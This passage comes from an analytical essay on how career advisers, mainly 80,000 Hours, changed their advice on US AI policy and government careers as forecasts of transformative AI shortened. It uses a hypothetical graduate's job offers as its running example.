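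Individuals can't easily see how the whole community is spread across career paths, so Ord also addresses funders, career advisers and movement builders. They have a better view but can also push everyone the same way. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" when it decided to concentrate on AI, and when an adviser has a large audience, many of its readers end up taking the same bet. A change in forecasts can also push people in one direction. If everyone who read November's updates left the slow paths at once and AI then arrived late, the community would have few senior officials in 2036.

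According to the interview summary, Ord thinks individuals don't each need to prepare for every possible arrival date. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to become influential over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Careers that depend on promotion best suit people whose chances of promotion are high compared with what they could do elsewhere. A good campaigner who would hate clearing drafts with six agencies should leave such a career to someone else, even if she expects AI to come late. Someone four years into a Commerce Department career, with a record of early promotions, may be right to stay even if she expects AI to come early, provided enough others are preparing for that.

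Tess isn't in that position yet, and she can't be sure how many others are preparing for AI to arrive early. If she works toward a senior post, she also has to accept a 40% chance, in this example, that AI arrives before she has much authority. The community's advocates can make up for that, but she would have only her work as a junior official.

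## How career advisers changed their recommendations

Few graduates calculate their own decision-importance figures before accepting a job. Many ask an adviser, and in AI safety the adviser with the widest reach is probably 80,000 Hours, whose newsletter goes to more than 500,000 subscribers. Since 2019, its advice on government careers has come to assume much less time before transformative AI arrives, but its advice on the three jobs Tess has been offered has hardly changed.

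### Credentials first, 2019 to 2023

*Working in US AI policy*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2019 and revised in July 2023, argues that hundreds of people should build expertise in the subject, with the goal of reaching a senior post as a political appointee or in the Senior Executive Service. 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI. It guessed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of becoming one, so perhaps 200 people would need to enter the field.

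80,000 Hours illustrated what a senior post might be worth by dividing the government's discretionary budget by the number of officials at each level. This gives $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $142 million for each appointee or member of the executive service. 80,000 Hours calls the method a very rough heuristic that probably exaggerates the influence of junior people.

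It suggested a policy or research job at a leading AI company as the best preparation. Its next suggestions were prestigious fellowships and, for many people, a law degree or master's from a top school followed by a federal job. It advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because promotion from them was so difficult.

The article gives no date for advanced AI and refers to changes over "the coming decades". One timing risk it describes is that an official might reach a senior post but see no critical moment for AI during her career, which is the opposite of Tess's risk. 80,000 Hours expected the median person on this path to have little social impact, and recommended the path for its small chance of a very large impact.

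The 10% guess weakens the case for Tess's ten-year climb to a senior post. If she has that chance of becoming senior and otherwise stays at an influence of 0.2, her senior influence would have to be about 20 times an advocate's for the Bureau to match advocacy on plain decision importance. The earlier calculations assumed five times. The Bureau would need the higher figure even if government were certain to stay in charge. The original case for government careers didn't make this comparison, and had less reason to in 2019, when there were few AI safety advocacy jobs.

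In the summer of 2021, about a dozen American policy professionals gave a series of talks on policy careers that drew more than 500 sign-ups. A written summary, which keeps the speakers anonymous, describes a typical path in which a new graduate spends a year or two in Congress or at a think tank, takes a master's or law degree, then uses a fellowship to enter government with as many credentials as possible. Someone who finished college in 2027 and took these steps in order would complete the fellowship between 2031 and 2034. Greenblatt's median date for automated AI research is early 2031. But they would spend much of that time doing policy work, so this path would delay their contribution less than a PhD of the same length.

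By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 80,000 Hours counted AI governance among its few top-recommended career paths. In a review of that path, it advised people early in their careers to build career capital they could use when an opportunity came up, rather than aim for a specific job. It described three kinds of government career: climbing through the ranks, becoming a subject expert who moves in and out of government, and taking a job for its immediate impact with no longer plan, as when an outsider leads a commission or helps with an urgent project. It didn't generally recommend planning on the third kind. The review still referred to work in "the coming years and decades". 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* dates the review's next update to August 2024.

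### A change of government and a change of strategy in 2025

In February 2025, while the new administration was cutting federal staff, an employee with almost four years in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* whether to leave. The adviser replied that staying could be worth it because the government had few people who understood AI and might soon have fewer. The adviser suggested think tanks and nonprofits as a fallback, and was less keen on the employee's own idea of moving to the Department of Agriculture.

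The adviser also expected "some gradual stabilisation in the government". That was optimistic for AI policy, given the office closures that followed. The reply doesn't mention that the employee might have been able to return later. If the post was permanent, they had probably served long enough to do so without competing against the general public, which would have made leaving less risky.

The following month, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mostly in how it spent its own time. It would write almost nothing new on unrelated subjects and set a higher bar for listing unrelated jobs. It also suggested that readers check whether they were acting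 on their own best-guess timelines, and consider work that would pay off sooner.

80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide applied this to policy careers. It suggested that readers who think the most important decisions will come in the next three to five years should probably move into AI work earlier. That might mean a shorter or part-time master's, a fellowship such as Horizon's or TechCongress's, or a job in Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

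It adds in a note that some career capital is still often worth building unless a reader is highly confident in very short timelines, for example that AGI is fairly likely by 2027. A year later, that exception is no longer far-fetched, because someone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' November forecast could call AGI by 2027 fairly likely. However, the forecasters' individual estimates differ too much to justify high confidence.

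### Three pieces of advice from 2026

In a February 2026 newsletter, 80,000 Hours told readers to avoid paths with "time-intensive prerequisites (like PhDs)", especially if they expected key decisions within a few years. It was summarising its November guide, but the advice against PhDs was now more prominent, having mostly been in a note in the guide.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, went further in an 80,000 Hours interview in May, shortly before the rewritten edition of his careers book came out. He described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the next, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

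Todd thinks a graduate and a senior official should aim at different scenarios. The graduate can do little by 2029 but could become much more useful within a few more years, so there is "a good prior" that younger people should plan for the middle scenario. The official already has most of the career capital she will ever have and can concentrate on the fastest scenario. Todd doesn't think most people should act as if only the next three years matter.

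His example of what a graduate could become is someone who has worked their way up through government for ten years. But Tess would not finish ten years until the end of 2036, well after companies automate AI research, even in his middle scenario. The example fits someone who joined in the early 2020s much better than someone joining now. For Tess, the middle scenario justifies spending about five years working her way up, unless many of the important decisions come after automation.

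Todd also says people can get into useful work in operations, communications, policy or government in "just a couple of months", even with no background in AI. The steps in 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview are to take a crash course, pick a type of work, ask people at the organisations you want to join what would make you a better candidate, apply widely and complete a project to show employers. That timeline is believable for a job at an advocacy group or on a campaign, but federal hiring usually takes longer.

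80,000 Hours is more cautious in its 2026 career review of US government work, written before the midterms. It calls the path to influence "long and politically constrained", and warns that an official could do harm by making the public think someone is managing the risks when nobody is. It still says government work may be the best way for people suited to it to have a social impact. It suggests election campaigns, fellowships, writing in public and junior think-tank jobs for those who aren't ready to apply for government jobs.

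It also lists PhDs among the degrees that are useful for government work. This may seem to conflict with the February newsletter, but the two are consistent if a PhD is useful to people who already have one and starting one is not worthwhile.

| Advice | Timeline assumed | Posts recommended | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 article, revised in 2023 | No date; "the coming decades" | Senior federal posts, after a job at an AI company if possible | Law degree or master's, fellowship |
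| 2021 talks | No date | Congress and think tanks, then agencies | One or two years' work, a degree, a fellowship |
| 2023 career review | "Coming years and decades" | Government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing, international work | Broad career capital |
| November 2025 guide | Perhaps three to five years to the key decisions | White House, major agencies, Congress, large states, think tanks | Shorter degree or fellowship if decisions are close |
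| February 2026 newsletter | Perhaps the next few years | Same as the November guide | No long prerequisites |
| Todd, May 2026 | Three scenarios, from about 2028 to decades away | Policy, communications, operations | A few months; longer for young people |
| 2026 career review | No date | Congress, political appointments, state government, think tanks | Fellowships, campaigns, networking, a degree for senior posts |

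### What stayed the same

Advisers recommended against PhDs before short AI timelines seemed to justify that advice. The 2021 speakers already thought that an American PhD took too long for most policy careers. They made exceptions for people who had already started one, could do it in the UK, wanted certain executive branch jobs or preferred work outside US policy. The November 2025 guide gives nearly the same exceptions. Shorter timelines made the advice more urgent, but advisers would probably have given it anyway.

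80,000 Hours also advised against low-level civil service jobs in both the article revised in 2023 and the 2026 review, because promotion takes too long. The earlier article recommended getting a degree to enter at a higher grade, while the later guides give more space to routes that avoid the lower grades altogether.

Tess's offer from the Bureau is a junior civil service job, so advisers would have recommended against it in either year. Her offer from the senator's office is a policy fellowship, which every version of their advice recommends. She already has a master's, so the debate about degrees doesn't affect her. The advice has changed much more for a 21-year-old choosing between a three-year law degree and an assistant's job in Congress.

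All the versions also treat relationships as essential. 80,000 Hours passes on a suggestion from officials it interviewed to find someone who is rising fast, become indispensable to them and rise with them. The officials thought this could lead to more impact, sooner, than almost any other route. It is also risky because it depends on one person, as those who had earned the trust of the White House chief of staff's office found this autumn.

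### What drove the changes

Career advisers' new urgency comes mostly from AI forecasts. 80,000 Hours gave shorter timelines as its first reason for changing strategy, and the November guide's advice on degrees depends on when the reader expects the key decisions to be made. But most of the guide explains how committees, agencies and hiring work, which is useful regardless of AI forecasts.

One writer published career recommendations that assumed a median date for AGI at the end of 2027, and thinks they helped people plan. The writer later moved the median to the end of 2029 but still endorsed the recommendations. This suggests that a two-year change in the forecast doesn't much affect this kind of advice, though perhaps people are slower to revise their advice than their forecasts.

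Politics changed which routes were open. Trump has abolished the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the article revised in 2023 lists first among its suggested fellowships. Elite degrees may also count for less under him, so advice to go to Yale Law School depends partly on who wins the next election. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under Biden, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

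New fellowships made it practical for advisers to recommend faster routes into policy. Horizon placed its first fellows in 2022, so nobody could have recommended it in 2019. Someone with technical skills but no contacts in Washington now has a recognised way in that takes a year or two.

Evidence about outcomes seems to have mattered least. 80,000 Hours drew on conversations in 2019 with three senior officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and various outside advisers and researchers. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could describe having a large positive impact, but it could not check their stories. People who had left early without achieving anything would have been at least as informative. 80,000 Hours says the 2026 review was based on "a medium-depth investigation".

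### Horizon, BlueDot and Probably Good

80,000 Hours refers readers to other advisers for practical details. The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowship, also publishes Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with more than 100 guides to institutions, clearances, networking and fellowships, covering biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. This kind of advice goes out of date more slowly than recommendations about which path to take, because knowing how a congressional committee hires is useful whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2038. Political changes can still make such advice outdated.

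BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI risk, offers one of the faster options. Its selective course on governing frontier AI takes six days full time, or longer part time. 80,000 Hours mentions alumni at RAND, GovAI and the government's AI testing centre, though a list of successful alumni has the same weakness here as it does for fellowships. Six days is enough for Tess to learn the main arguments and decide whether she likes the subject, but she would need much more to become the person a senator's office calls about chip smuggling.

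Probably Good, another careers nonprofit, advises people on a wider range of problems. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, it named Probably Good as one of the groups still doing this work. A reader who doubts that AI will transform anything soon may get more suitable advice there.

### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the advisers are still too slow. According to the August 2026 case against long preparation, people have one to four years, and Jurkovic's complaint about slow plans applies to many of the careers that advisers recommend. All the advice in the table came out before November's forecasts, so it could soon look dated.

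Others think advisers and their readers have become too hasty. Ord argues in *broad timelines* that the community undervalues slower work. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. Switching loses time even if AI does come early. If Tess spent six months of 2027 moving from a good fellowship to a slightly better campaign, she would lose a quarter of the two years before January 2029.

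A third criticism is that some people may no longer get advice. When 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy, one reader replied that it was giving up a trusted, widely known service that smaller groups couldn't soon replace. The reader argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world also needed nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whatever they believed about AI. Many of these specialists are already officials with authority that Tess could not match for a decade, and an organisation that talks mostly about AI may not reach them.

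80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website for AI and might still create one. For now, it was deciding how to use its existing staff and site, which didn't reflect how urgent it thought the situation was. It also said it would still cover nuclear and biological risks where they affected how the arrival of AI would go. The reply is reasonable on honesty, since an adviser shouldn't hide what it believes. It doesn't fully resolve the worry about reach, and 80,000 Hours accepted that it might lose some of its traditional audience.

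### Money and track record

In the article revised in 2023, 80,000 Hours discloses that Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. Open Philanthropy, which wanted more people in these careers, also started Horizon's fellowship, so 80,000 Hours and one of the programmes it recommends have depended on the same donor. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations would be, though this doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

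Todd was promoting a book in May, and the interview summary includes a request to order it that week to help it reach the bestseller lists, along with advertisements for jobs at 80,000 Hours. An upbeat message about how quickly people can start helping suits a book launch, though Todd also says in the interview that the situation frightens him.

The advice is also mostly for Americans. A reader who asked in 2019 whether similar work in the European Union would be valuable was told that it probably would, but that few of the top AI companies were based there. According to the 2026 review, most federal posts require citizenship. The Canadian developer who spent years trying to enter AI policy had done much of what these guides suggest, but Canada had far fewer places to apply.

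Around 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd says those who did are now often very senior in nonprofits, research teams and governments. He also describes Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student who tried several paths, worked on evidence-based policy, moved into AI and became head of AI policy at a British think tank. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people followed the 2016 advice without success. The people Todd mentions have also had ten years to advance, so their success is good evidence for having started in 2016 but little evidence of what someone who starts in 2027 can achieve by 2029.
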